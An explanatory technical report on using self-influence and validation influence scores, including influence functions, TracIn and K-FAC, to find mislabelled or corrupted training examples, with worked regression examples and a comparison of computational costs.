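# Self-influence and validation influence as signals of corrupted training data

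## The two scores and the task of finding bad training data

A machine-learning model learns from a training set, such as labeled photographs, emails marked as spam or not, or questions with answers. Large training sets usually contain some bad examples, and checking every example by hand takes a very long time. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, describe a complete check of a well-known collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. Seven undergraduate volunteers worked on it for about two years and found that roughly 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Few datasets are checked this thoroughly. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, point out that training sets have outgrown people's ability to curate them.

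Someone who can inspect only a tenth or a fifth of the data needs a score for choosing which examples to check first. Self-influence and validation influence are two such scores, and both measure how a single training example affects the trained model. Self-influence is the example's effect on the model's error on that same example. Validation influence is its effect on the model's error on separate data that the developers held back from training. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, proposed using self-influence to direct human reviewers to mislabelled emails, partly because they assumed that the reviewers had no test data to measure against.

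### Measuring an example by removing it

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. The loss measures how badly the output fits an example's label. It is near zero when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it gives that label a low one. The gradient of the loss on an example lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction that would raise the loss fastest, so training steps go the opposite way. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained parameters. In a direction of sharp curvature, even a small shift in the parameters raises the training loss a lot, which means that the training data as a whole tightly constrain the parameters in that direction.

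The direct way to measure what an example does is leave-one-out retraining: remove the example, train again on the rest, and compare the two models. (Statisticians have long used the same idea to find influential data points, for instance in Cook's distance.) Write θ for the parameters after training on everything, θ′ for the parameters after training without the example z, and L for the loss. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, define the two scores as follows, with V standing for the validation set and L(V, θ) for the average loss over it:

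self-influence of z = L(z, θ′) − L(z, θ)

validation influence of z = L(V, θ′) − L(V, θ)

Both scores are the loss after removing a training example minus the loss before removing it. A mislabelled example tends to have high self-influence because nothing else in the training set supports its label. For example, a model trained on a picture of a cat labelled "chair" may have learned to output "chair" for that one picture. If the picture is removed from the training set, the model will output "cat", and its loss on the label "chair" will be large. This is close to what researchers call memorization, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) treats a standard memorization score as a form of self-influence. If the wrong label has also made the model worse at the task in general, removing the example lowers the validation loss, so its validation influence is negative. Interpreting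 a negative score this way requires a trusted validation set that has correct labels and represents the task.

Suppose a model predicts delivery times with a single number, θ, and its loss on a delivery that took y days is ½(θ − y)². The training data are 2, 2, 3, 3 and a mistyped 10, so training sets θ to their mean, 4. Retraining without the 10 lowers θ to 2.5 and raises the loss on the 10 from 18 to about 28.1, so the 10 has a self-influence of 10.1. If the validation set consists of a 2 and a 3, its average loss falls from 1.25 to about 0.13, so the 10 has a validation influence of −1.1. In this example, both scores single out the typing error. For comparison, each of the correct 2s has a self-influence of 1.1 and a validation influence of +0.9.

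Under the removal convention, a suspicious example therefore has high self-influence and negative validation influence. Papers use different sign conventions, so results that agree can look contradictory. Koh and Liang computed the effect of increasing an example's training weight, which reverses the sign relative to removal, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence*. Accordingly, a positive score marks a harmful training example in Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli's *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026). Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, call influence positive when the example improves the model, which agrees with the removal convention.

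The sign of self-influence also varies between papers. Zhu and Cangelosi write it with a leading minus sign, so under their assumptions no score can exceed zero. They then rank the scores in descending order to put mislabelled examples at the top, which works only if the ranking uses absolute values. *Integrated Influence* (2025) uses the negative of self-influence to indicate a wrong label. This report uses the removal convention from here on, whichever sign a paper used.

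### Estimating the scores without retraining

Scoring n training examples by leave-one-out takes n retrainings, which is out of the question for a large model. The influence function, which Koh and Liang adapted from robust statistics, replaces the retraining with a calculation at the trained parameters. At θ the gradients of all n training examples average to zero, because training has reached the lowest point of the average loss. Removing z takes its share, g(z)/n, out of that balance, where g(z) is the gradient on z. The parameters then have to shift until the remaining gradients balance again. The Hessian H determines how far: the shift is about (1/n) · H⁻¹ g(z), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of whatever loss one wants to measure, g(m), gives the estimated change in that loss:

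change in loss on m ≈ (1/n) · g(m)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The raised T means that one multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. The two scores differ only in what stands on the left:

self-influence ≈ (1/n) · g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

validation influence ≈ (1/n) · g(V)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Self-influence has the example's own gradient on both sides, so it behaves like a squared length. It cannot be negative as long as the loss curves upwards in every direction, and doubling the gradient quadruples it. Validation influence replaces one of the two gradients with the average validation gradient, g(V), so it measures agreement between two different gradients. It is positive when z and the validation data pull the parameters in similar directions, and negative when they pull in opposing directions. An example with a very large gradient can still score close to zero, either because its pull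 is unrelated to the validation data or because it helps some validation examples and harms others about equally.

In the delivery example, the Hessian is 1, the gradient on the 10 is −6 and the average validation gradient is 1.5. The estimates are therefore 36/5 = 7.2 for self-influence and −9/5 = −1.8 for validation influence, while the exact values are 10.1 and −1.1. The estimates have the right signs but the wrong sizes because the formula is meant for small changes, and removing one of five data points is a large change.

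The inverse Hessian also explains why two examples with the same loss can have quite different self-influence. Koh and Liang worked this out for logistic regression, a simple classifier. An example that the model fits badly has a large gradient, which raises its influence. But influence also depends on how tightly the other training examples constrain the model's parameters in the direction of that gradient. The constraint is weaker in directions where the data vary little, so an example whose gradient points in such a direction has more influence.

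The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the Hessian has positive curvature in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues stress that neural networks usually violate both assumptions, because developers rarely train them to convergence and their loss surfaces have flat and downward-curving directions. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal, which makes the inverse usable but moves the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect.

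Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, did without the Hessian. Their method, TracIn, follows the training run itself. Whenever the training procedure takes a step on z, the parameters move by −η · g(z), where η is the step size, and the loss on m falls by about η times the product of g(m) and g(z). The sum of these reductions over the run is the influence of z on m. Replaying every step would be impractical, so the usable version takes k checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training, and computes the gradients at each of them:

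TracIn(z, m) = η₁ · g₁(m)ᵀ g₁(z) + … + ηₖ · gₖ(m)ᵀ gₖ(z)

When m is z itself, the TracIn score is a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths. When m is the validation set, it is a weighted sum of dot products between z's gradient and the average validation gradient. The score is positive when training on z lowered the loss, which matches the sign convention for removal. However, TracIn estimates what an example contributed during training, while leave-one-out measures how the loss would change if the model were trained without it. Pruthi and colleagues give duplicates as the case where this difference matters. Deleting one of two identical examples changes almost nothing because the other remains, but TracIn gives each copy a score for its own contribution.

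### Kinds of corruption

Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, distinguish two patterns of label error. Under uniform label noise, every wrong class is equally likely. For example, if 18% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong, each of the nine wrong classes receives 2% of the examples of any given class. Under class-dependent label noise, most errors turn one particular class into another. Jørgensen and colleagues created this kind of noise by relabelling 20% of the handwritten 9s in a dataset as 4s. It also occurs naturally. Larson and Leach found a better category for 3,878 documents labelled "letter" in the RVL-CDIP collection, and 3,253 of them were memos. Such errors reinforce one another, and Larson and Leach observe that a model trained on them learns the mistaken convention and applies it with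 high confidence. Uniform errors are scattered, so they give a model much less of a pattern to learn.

Other examples are bad because of their input. An anomaly is an example whose input, not only its label, is unlike the rest of the data. Myrtakis and colleagues added pictures of clothing, labeled as digits, to a set of handwritten digits, and they also count members of a very rare class as anomalies. A corrupted input is an ordinary example that has been damaged, such as a digit with stripes across it, but still has the right label. Anomalies are not always mistakes. Hammoudeh and Lowd list measurement error among their natural causes, but also samples from the rare end of a genuine distribution, which a developer may want to keep. The repair also depends on the kind of corruption. About half of the label errors in RVL-CDIP are documents that fit none of the 16 categories, so they can only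 be removed unless the label set changes.

In deliberate poisoning, an attacker plants examples to change how the model behaves, and very few can be enough. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 planted documents compromised language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A score that ranks most mislabelled pictures in the top fifth would be of little use for finding 250 documents among many millions, because nobody could read a fifth of the training data.

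### Measuring how well a ranking works

Researchers usually test a score by corrupting some training examples, training a model on the resulting data, and counting how many of the corrupted examples rank near the top. For example, if 100 of 1,000 examples are wrong, a reviewer who inspects the 200 highest-ranked examples might find 80 of the wrong ones.

- The detection rate, or recall, is the share of all wrong examples that the reviewer found: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
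- Precision is the share of inspected examples that were wrong: 80 out of 200, or 40%.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here about 53%, and is high only when both are high.

A random ranking would have put about 20 wrong examples among those 200, for a detection rate of 20% and a precision of 10%.

The choice of measure affects how results compare. Koh and Liang plot the detection rate against the share of data inspected, as do Pruthi and colleagues. Myrtakis and colleagues report F1 and cut the ranking at the known number of corrupted examples. If 100 examples are corrupted and 60 of them rank in the top 100, then precision, recall and F1 are all 60%. This test is stricter than letting the reviewer look at twice as many examples, and it depends on the number of corrupted examples, which nobody knows in practice. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training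 Data Attribution* (2025) uses AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong example ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

The measure that Tan and colleagues call precision is actually the detection rate, because their formula divides the number of errors found by the total number of errors. Their results for random selection confirm this, rising from 20% when 20% of the data is inspected to 70% when 70% is inspected. The precision of a random ranking would have stayed at 20%, the share of labels that they had corrupted.

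Tan and colleagues computed both scores with their own estimator and found slightly fewer of the planted errors with validation influence than with self-influence. They took this as a sign that self-influence may be the better way to find "incorrect or outlier data", and added that it takes less computation because it needs no validation set. It is an open question whether either claim holds for other estimators and other kinds of corruption.

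## What exact calculation shows about each score

For linear regression, a short formula gives the exact effect of removing any training example, without retraining. The formula shows which properties of an example raise each score. It also makes it possible to work through small cases by hand where only one score reveals the error.

### Least squares

Linear regression predicts a label y as xᵀθ, a weighted sum of the input features x. Training minimizes the sum of the loss ½(y − xᵀθ)² over the training set. After training, each example has a residual and a leverage. The residual e is the label minus the prediction, so it measures how badly the model fits the example. The leverage h is how much the prediction on an example rises when its own label rises by 1. Leverage is near 0 for an example with many similar neighbours, because their labels largely determine the prediction, and near 1 for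 an example whose input resembles nothing else in the data, because the prediction depends almost entirely on its own label. The formula is h = xᵀA⁻¹x, where A is the Hessian multiplied by n.

Now remove the example, retrain, and call its residual under the new model e′. The new model would have come out exactly the same if the example had stayed in the training set with its label changed to the new model's prediction, because an example that the model fits perfectly exerts no pull. That change would lower the label by e′, and by the definition of leverage it would lower the prediction on the example by h·e′. Measured against the original label, the residual therefore grows from e to e + h·e′. But this larger residual is e′ itself, so

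e′ = e / (1 − h)

The self-influence is the new loss minus the old one:

self-influence = ½e′² − ½e² = ½e² · (1/(1 − h)² − 1)

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the same 1/(1 − h) factor for the shift in the parameters. *Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models* (2014) derives the factor with a standard matrix identity and notes that a single fit is enough to find the influence of every point.

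Self-influence thus combines misfit (e) with isolation (h). With a residual of 1, an example with leverage 0.1 has a self-influence of 0.12, one with leverage 0.5 has 1.5, and one with leverage 0.9 has 49.5. An example with residual 1 and leverage 0.5 scores higher than one with residual 3 and leverage 0.1. A correct example in a sparse region can therefore outrank a wrong one in a crowded region, which is one reason rare but correct examples are flagged as suspect.

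The validation influence follows from the same argument. Removing the example shifts the parameters by −A⁻¹x·e′. Take a validation example with input v and residual r, and write c for vᵀA⁻¹x, which measures how strongly the training label affects the prediction on v. The validation residual changes from r to r + c·e′, so

validation influence = average over the validation set of (r·c·e′ + ½c²·e′²)

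The first term is positive when the training example pushes the validation prediction closer to the validation label, and negative when it pushes the prediction further away. The second term is never negative.

Self-influence is zero or positive for harmful and helpful examples alike, so only its size is informative. If removing an example lowered the loss on that example, the new parameters would do better on it than the old ones and at least as well on the rest of the data. The old parameters would then not have been the minimum.

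### Cook's distance and DFFITS

Statisticians have used close relatives of self-influence since the late 1970s. Cook's distance adds up the squared changes in all the training predictions when one example is left out, and divides the sum by p·s², where p is the number of parameters and s² the estimated variance of the errors. In terms of residual and leverage this comes to

D = e²·h / ((1 − h)²·p·s²)

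Comparing the two formulas gives self-influence = p·s²·(1 − h/2)·D. Since p and s² are the same for every example, and 1 − h/2 lies between ½ and 1, ranking by self-influence is almost the same as ranking by Cook's distance. *Influence Sketching* (2016) applies Cook's distance to large-scale regressions.

DFFITS (short for "difference in fits") is the change in the prediction on the example itself, h·e/(1 − h), divided by the standard error of that prediction. Its sign is the same as the residual's, so it shows whether the label lies above or below the fitted line, but not whether the example does harm.

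*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) uses the name "self-influence" for leverage alone, computed on a neural network's features. In linear regression, leverage depends only on the inputs, so it can find an unusual input but gives the same score whether the label is right or wrong. Leverage computed on a network's features may do better, because training on the labels has shaped those features.

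### Where the first-order estimate goes wrong

For least squares, the influence function from the previous section estimates self-influence as h·e². The exact value is larger by a factor of (1 − h/2)/(1 − h)², which is 1.17 at a leverage of 0.1, 3 at 0.5 and 55 at 0.9. The estimate is therefore good for ordinary examples but poor for isolated ones. Hu and Hu's team show that this error can change the ranking of the scores as well as their sizes. In one of their examples, the point with the highest estimated influence is not the one whose removal changes the prediction most.

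In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) drew 1,000 points around a line with slope −1 and added a single point at x = y = 1,000,000. That point pulls the fitted slope to nearly +1, and dropping it brings the slope back to nearly −1. Yet when they used first-order influence on the slope to choose one point to drop, they got one of the 1,000 ordinary points.

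Self-influence behaves the same way on these data. The outlier pulls the line so close to itself that its residual is only about 0.002, and the first-order estimate of its self-influence is about 0.000004, compared with about 0.005 for a typical point. Its exact self-influence is about two trillion, because when the model is trained without the outlier, its prediction for that point is off by two million. For a gross input error like this one, the usual first-order estimate therefore misses a point that the exact leave-one-out score flags.

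### One mistyped reading

The delivery-time model from the previous section, which predicts the mean of its training data, is a linear regression without input features. Each of the n training examples in such a model has leverage 1/n, so differences in self-influence come only from misfit. Suppose the training readings are 9, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 11 and a mistyped 20, so their mean is 11. The table gives the exact scores for two sets of trusted validation readings, one averaging 10 and the other 11.

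| Training value | Residual | Self-influence | Validation influence, trusted average 10 | Validation influence, trusted average 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −2 | 0.47 | +0.25 | +0.02 |
| 10 | −1 | 0.12 | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 9 | 9.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Removing the 20 lowers the mean from 11 to 10 and raises the loss on the 20 from 40.5 to 50, so its self-influence is 9.5. If the trusted readings average 10, the model predicts them better without the 20, so its validation influence is −0.5. Both scores flag the error, and the 20 is the only value with a negative validation influence.

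If the trusted readings average 11, the self-influence of the 20 is still 9.5, since the calculation does not use the trusted readings, but its validation influence is now +0.5, the highest in the table. The model predicts 11 only because the typing error offsets the other readings, which are low compared with the trusted ones, so removing it moves the prediction away from the trusted average. The positive score is correct in that the 20 lowers loss on these validation data, but a reviewer who read it as a sign of a good label would keep the mistake.

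The sign changes at a trusted average of 10.5, halfway between the model's prediction with the 20 and its prediction without it. For any model of this kind, an example looks harmful when the trusted average is closer to the mean of the other training data than to the mean of all of them. An error of half a unit in the trusted average can therefore hide a typing error of about ten units.

### Masking

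Self-influence compares an example with the rest of the training set, so it depends on the rest being mostly right. Suppose the training set has five correct readings of 10 and five wrong readings of 20, and the trusted average is 10. The model predicts 15 and misses every reading by 5. Self-influence is 2.93 for all ten readings, so it can't rank them. Validation influence is −2.62 for each 20 and +2.93 for each 10, which separates the two groups completely.

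If one more reading is wrong, self-influence ranks the correct readings as more suspect than the wrong ones. With four correct readings of 10 and six wrong readings of 20, the mean is 16, and self-influence is 4.22 for each correct reading and 1.88 for each wrong one. Validation influence still gives the wrong readings negative scores and the correct ones positive scores. A later section describes experiments with varying corruption rates that test how far this advantage extends to larger models.

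Statisticians call the first problem masking and the second swamping. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (2010) explains that masking occurs because, after an analyst leaves out one outlier, the others still distort the fit or inflate the estimated error variance, so the omitted one does not stand out. In swamping, the outliers distort the fit so much that good examples look bad. The paper calls Cook's distance and DFFITS simple and effective when there is only one outlier.

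Masking does not require half the data to be wrong. A few similar examples can be enough if they are isolated from everything else. Hu and Hu's team calculate its size for c identical copies of an example, each with leverage h. Removing all c copies changes a prediction by

c·(1 − h) / (1 − c·h)

times as much as removing one. This is always more than c, and it grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. In the example with five 20s, c is 5 and h is 0.1, so the ratio is 9: removing one 20 lowers the mean by 0.56, and removing all five lowers it by 5. The loss on a 20 rises from 12.5 to 15.4 when it leaves alone and to 50 when all five leave together.

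An isolated group can also mask its members from validation influence. The score depends on how far the parameters move when one example is removed, and if a near-duplicate remains, they may barely move. Huang and Burt's group prove this for two outliers at nearly the same place. As the pair moves further from the rest of the data, the effect on the fitted slope of removing either one alone falls to zero, while the effect of removing both does not. Even a perfectly trusted validation set would not help, because removing a single outlier barely changes the model.

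The same paper also tested a more realistic case, with 1,000 points around a line of slope −1 and a cluster of ten points far to the right. The fitted slope was 0.52 with the cluster and −0.99 without it. The goal was to find the ten points whose removal would change the slope most. Scoring each point once, even by exact deletion, selected some cluster points and some ordinary ones, and removing them did not make the slope negative.

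A greedy procedure found exactly the ten cluster points by repeatedly removing the highest-scoring point, refitting the model and rescoring the remaining points. This works here because each deletion reduces the cluster's influence on the fit. It cannot fix self-influence in the case of five 10s and five 20s, where all the points tie at first and the procedure keeps removing whichever value it happens to remove first. If that value is 10, it removes all the correct readings. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) also predicts that leave-one-out detection will miss many influential points when they form a cluster.

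### Wrong labels in logistic regression

Most experiments on corrupted labels use classifiers, for which the size of the error depends on a probability. Logistic regression with two classes is the simplest case. Let q be the probability that the trained model gives to the label in the dataset, whether or not that label is correct. The gradient on the example is its input x multiplied by 1 − q, with a plus or minus sign that depends on the label. The first-order estimate of self-influence is therefore

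self-influence ≈ (1 − q)² · xᵀH⁻¹x / n

The first factor is the squared error, and the rest measures isolation.

Suppose the model gives 95% probability to the true class of an email. If the email is labeled correctly, q is 0.95 and the squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025. If it is mislabeled, q is 0.05 and the squared error is 0.95² = 0.9025, which is 361 times as large. The isolation factor is the same in both cases because, at fixed parameters, it does not depend on the label. The loss is only about 58 times as large for the mislabeled email. But loss and estimated self-influence always rank two equally isolated examples in the same order, since both rise as q falls. Self-influence can therefore improve on a ranking by loss only through the isolation factor.

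Validation influence contains the example's gradient once, rather than twice as in self-influence. Changing the label from right to wrong reverses the gradient's direction and makes it 19 times as long, so the estimated validation influence is multiplied by −19. An email that would have been mildly helpful with the correct label is strongly harmful with the wrong one. Mislabelling therefore changes both scores greatly, provided that the model still assigns a high probability to the true class.

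### Fading after memorization

A flexible model trained for long enough may memorize an example's wrong label and so stop predicting its true class. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) shows that this is unavoidable in one sense, since an algorithm that cannot predict a label without having seen it can fit that label only by memorizing it.

If the model now gives 99% probability to the wrong label, the squared error drops from 0.9025 to 0.0001. A correctly labelled example that the model fits with 95% confidence has a squared error 25 times as large, so it now ranks above the mislabelled one. The gradient and the estimated validation influence also shrink, but in proportion to 1 − q rather than its square. At a fixed isolation factor, validation influence falls 95-fold and self-influence falls about 9,000-fold.

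One might expect the inverse Hessian to make up for this, since a memorized example tends to be an isolated one. In logistic regression it cannot. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, define the leverage of an example in logistic regression as h = q(1 − q) · xᵀH⁻¹x / n, which is again at most 1. Substituting this into the estimate of self-influence gives

self-influence ≈ h · (1 − q) / q

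With q at 0.99, the estimate cannot exceed about 0.01, however isolated the example is.

Exact self-influence does not fade as the model memorizes a mislabeled example. If a model trained without the example would give its wrong label only 5% probability, removing the example raises its loss from 0.01 to 3.0, an increase about 300 times the largest possible estimate. Memorized errors have high self-influence almost by definition, since the usual memorization score is a form of it. Only the estimate that uses gradients at the end of training misses them. According to *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024), influence functions and TracIn, when used for self-influence, in effect compute the size of each example's own gradient, which memorization shrinks almost to zero.

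One of two partial remedies, from Rubinstein and Hopkins, is to divide each first-order estimate by 1 − h, which accounts for the change in the Hessian when the example is removed. They tested this on a classifier that tells trucks from cars, after adding a mislabelled test image to its training data. The ordinary influence function tended to underestimate how much removing the image would change the prediction on it, while the rescaled version came much closer to the true effect. The correction matters most when the model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more, and is small under strong regularization (a penalty on large parameters).

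The other remedy is to use gradients from before the model memorized the label, as TracIn does when its checkpoints include early ones. Pruthi and colleagues found that different checkpoints reveal different errors, so a score from only one, early or late, can miss errors that another would catch. In their image data, ranking by the 30th checkpoint put more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while ranking by the 150th put more mislabelled trucks there.

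### Why validation influences cancel out

First-order validation influences sum to zero over the training set, which affects how one should read a negative score. Each example's estimated validation influence is its own gradient multiplied by the same quantity, g(V)ᵀH⁻¹/n. The training gradients sum to zero at the minimum, so the influences do too. *Less Is Better* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) states this result as a lemma.

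In the example with one mistyped reading and a trusted average of 10, the first-order estimates are −0.9 for the 20, +0.2 for each 9, +0.1 for each 10 and 0 for each 11, which sum to zero. The exact leave-one-out values in the table sum to about +0.59 because they include the second term of the formula, which is never negative. With a trusted average of 11, the average validation gradient is zero, so every first-order estimate is zero, including the one for the 20, and the influence function would have given no ranking.

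Even a perfectly clean training set therefore contains examples with negative validation influence, unless every influence is zero. Suppose the 20 is removed, leaving nine correct readings that average 10, and the trusted readings average 10.2. Each 9 then has a validation influence of −0.017 by exact calculation, although it is correct. So a negative sign is weak evidence of corruption, though a strongly negative score is better evidence.

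Wang and Zhu's team tested a method that drops every training example with a harmful first-order score. The method did very well on the validation set used to compute the scores but failed on separate test data. The zero-sum property helps explain this result, because this rule almost always deletes some examples, regardless of the quality of the data.

Validation influences are guaranteed to sum to zero over the training set only at a true minimum of the loss without a separate regularization penalty. With such a penalty, the example gradients balance the penalty's gradient instead of summing to zero, so the influences need not cancel. Koh and Liang include the penalty in each example's loss, which restores the zero sum but means that removing an example also removes its share of the penalty. Stopping training early also breaks the zero sum, because the average gradient has not reached zero.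 Self-influence estimates are all zero or positive when the loss curves upwards, so they cannot cancel and offer no natural threshold between good and bad examples.

### What fails when the loss is not convex

The results for linear and logistic regression rely on a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. A neural network's loss has many minima. Li and Chen describe how a small change in the training data can send training into a different minimum, a shift that gradients at the old minimum cannot predict.

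The exact formula in terms of residual and leverage then no longer holds in general. Self-influence can also be negative, because the proof that it never is assumes that both models have reached the lowest possible loss. Retraining without an example may by chance end in a minimum that fits the example better. Leave-one-out no longer has a single answer either, since the result depends on the random starting point and the order of the data. The definition of memorization in *SoK* (2023) therefore averages over the randomness of training.

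The local results hold under weaker assumptions. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) derives the influence function without assuming convexity. The derivation requires a smooth loss and a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible. The influence function then predicts how that point moves when the weights on the data change. The zero-sum property holds at any such point of an unregularized training loss, and estimates of self-influence remain non-negative if the point is a local minimum. Fading does not depend on convexity either, because an example that a network fits almost perfectly has almost no gradient, whatever the shape of the loss elsewhere.

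For some models of neural networks, the effect of leaving out a training example can still be calculated exactly. *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (2023) replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model for which this effect can be derived analytically. The results matched the change in predictions when real networks were retrained without each of 90 randomly chosen examples.

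Koh and Liang tested the influence function on a small image network with 2,616 parameters. The network had not converged, and its Hessian was not guaranteed to be positive definite. After they added a damping constant, the predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential training examples. They retrained for 30,000 steps from the existing parameters rather than from a random start. The test therefore supports the prediction of local shifts, but gives little information about what happens when retraining leads to a different minimum.

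## What each score costs to compute

Whether self-influence takes less computation than validation influence depends on the estimator. Tan and colleagues suggest that it saves computation because it doesn't need a validation set. With TracIn, it takes about 2% less, but with the classical influence function it can take thousands of times more. Doing without a validation set often saves more human work than computation, because nobody has to check the set's labels.

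The counts below assume 50,000 training examples, 1,000 validation examples and, for TracIn, 5 checkpoints. With exact leave-one-out, the two scores would take almost the same amount of compute, because both require the same 50,000 retrained models. Self-influence also requires each model's loss on the example left out of its training, while validation influence requires each model's loss on all 1,000 validation examples. But computing 1,000 losses takes less than 2% of the time of a single pass through the training data, and training usually takes many passes.

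### TracIn

TracIn needs the gradient of every training example at every checkpoint, a total of 250,000 gradients. Self-influence uses the squared length of each one. Validation influence also needs 1,000 validation gradients per checkpoint, which brings the total to 255,000. It uses the dot product of each training gradient with the average validation gradient, which takes about as long to compute as a squared length.

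This count relies on averaging the validation gradients before multiplying, which gives the same score as averaging the products. In practice the extra computing time is probably below 2%, since software computes the average gradient of a batch faster than separate gradients for each example.

Scoring every pair of training and validation examples separately takes 50,000 × 1,000 × 5 = 250 million products. For an image network with 11 million parameters, storing the 1,000 validation gradients at one checkpoint also takes 44 GB of memory at four bytes per number.

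Computing a separate score for each training-validation pair is unnecessary if the aim is only to rank training examples by their average effect. Separate scores are needed to find which validation examples a training example harms, or to combine the effects in another way, such as counting the harmed examples. They also reveal influence cancellation, where a training example helps some validation examples and harms others about equally. Averaging the validation gradients within each class takes less computation than scoring every pair. With ten classes it requires 2.5 million products, and it still shows whether a training example harms one class while helping another.

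### Iterative solvers

The influence function uses only the final parameters, so it needs 50,000 training gradients instead of 250,000. However, it also needs the inverse Hessian, which is far too large to compute directly for a network with millions of parameters. Koh and Liang used LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm), which finds H⁻¹v for one vector v at a time. It starts with u = v and repeats the step

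new u = v + u − Hu

When u stops changing, Hu equals v, so u is H⁻¹v. For example, if H were the number 0.5 and v were 1, u would go from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approach 2, which is 1/0.5. Each step estimates H from one or a few random training examples and computes Hu without writing out H, which takes about as much computation as one gradient. Koh and Liang got accurate results by running 5,000 steps ten times and averaging, so one solve took about as much computation as 50,000 gradients.

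For validation influence, v is the average validation gradient, g(V). One solve gives H⁻¹g(V), and the dot product of this vector with each training gradient gives all 50,000 scores. The total work is equivalent to computing about 101,000 gradients: 50,000 for the solve, 50,000 for the training gradients and 1,000 for the validation gradients.

For self-influence, v is the training example's own gradient, so every example needs its own solve. The total work is equivalent to computing about 2.5 billion gradients, roughly 25,000 times as much as validation influence takes when the validation examples are scored together. Scoring each validation example separately would take 1,000 solves, a fiftieth as many as self-influence.

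Shorter solves reduce the computation for both scores, but self-influence still needs 50,000 solves. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, show how to choose the number of steps per solve from the largest curvature of the loss. In their examples, they recommend at least 150 steps for ResNet-18, an image network, and 2,000 for Mistral 7B, a language model. Each step takes three forward passes and one backward pass over a batch of data. At 150 steps per solve, validation influence needs 150 steps because it uses one solve, while self-influence needs 7.5 million.

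*FastIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) reports that it took more than two hours to find the most influential of about 390,000 training examples for a single test example, using a language model with 14.7 million trainable parameters. Scoring only 1,000 candidates still took about 11 minutes, nearly all of it spent on the inverse-Hessian solve. At that rate, a separate solve for each training example would take about eight years on one GPU.

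Guo and colleagues cut the search to about a minute and a half by tuning the solver, using four GPUs and scoring only the training examples most similar to the test example. Scoring only similar examples doesn't help with cleaning a dataset, because every example needs a score. With the tuned solver alone, computing self-influence for the whole training set would still take about two years on one GPU.

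Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function*, ran into this problem with much smaller models, mostly logistic regressions. Their training sets were labelled by rough rules instead of by people. For validation influence, they summed the validation gradients and ran LiSSA on the sum. They also wanted to divide other influence scores by the square root of self-influence, so that examples with a large effect on everything would not dominate. Computing self-influence with LiSSA required a separate run for each example, which they called "intolerable" even though their largest training set had only 30,400 examples, so they switched to K-FAC.

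### Approximating the Hessian once

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which replaces the Hessian with an approximation that is easy to invert. K-FAC treats the layers of a network as independent. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, it stores an M × M matrix, A, which describes how the inputs vary together, and a P × P matrix, S, which does the same for the gradients at the outputs. If M and P are both 1,000, the layer's part of the full Hessian has a trillion entries, while A and S together have two million. After inverting A and S once, one can approximate H⁻¹v for any v with two matrix multiplications per layer instead of hundreds or thousands of solver steps.

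Self-influence becomes especially simple in a layer that processes one input vector per example. Write a for that input and s for the gradient at the layer's output. Leaving out the factor 1/n and any damping, the layer contributes

(aᵀA⁻¹a) · (sᵀS⁻¹s)

The first factor is large when the input is unusual and the second when the error is unusual, much like isolation and misfit in linear regression. Convolutional layers and the layers of language models process many positions per example, so they need the full matrix multiplications, which take about as much compute as the gradients for a batch of roughly M or P positions.

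K-FAC makes self-influence practical to compute, but it still takes more computation than averaged validation influence, because it applies the inverse once for every training example rather than once in total.

Grosse and colleagues used a refined version, EK-FAC, on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. At that size, computing the training gradients takes more compute than any other step. Doing so for the whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which they estimate at millions of dollars. Both scores need these gradients, so the choice of score makes less difference to the total compute.

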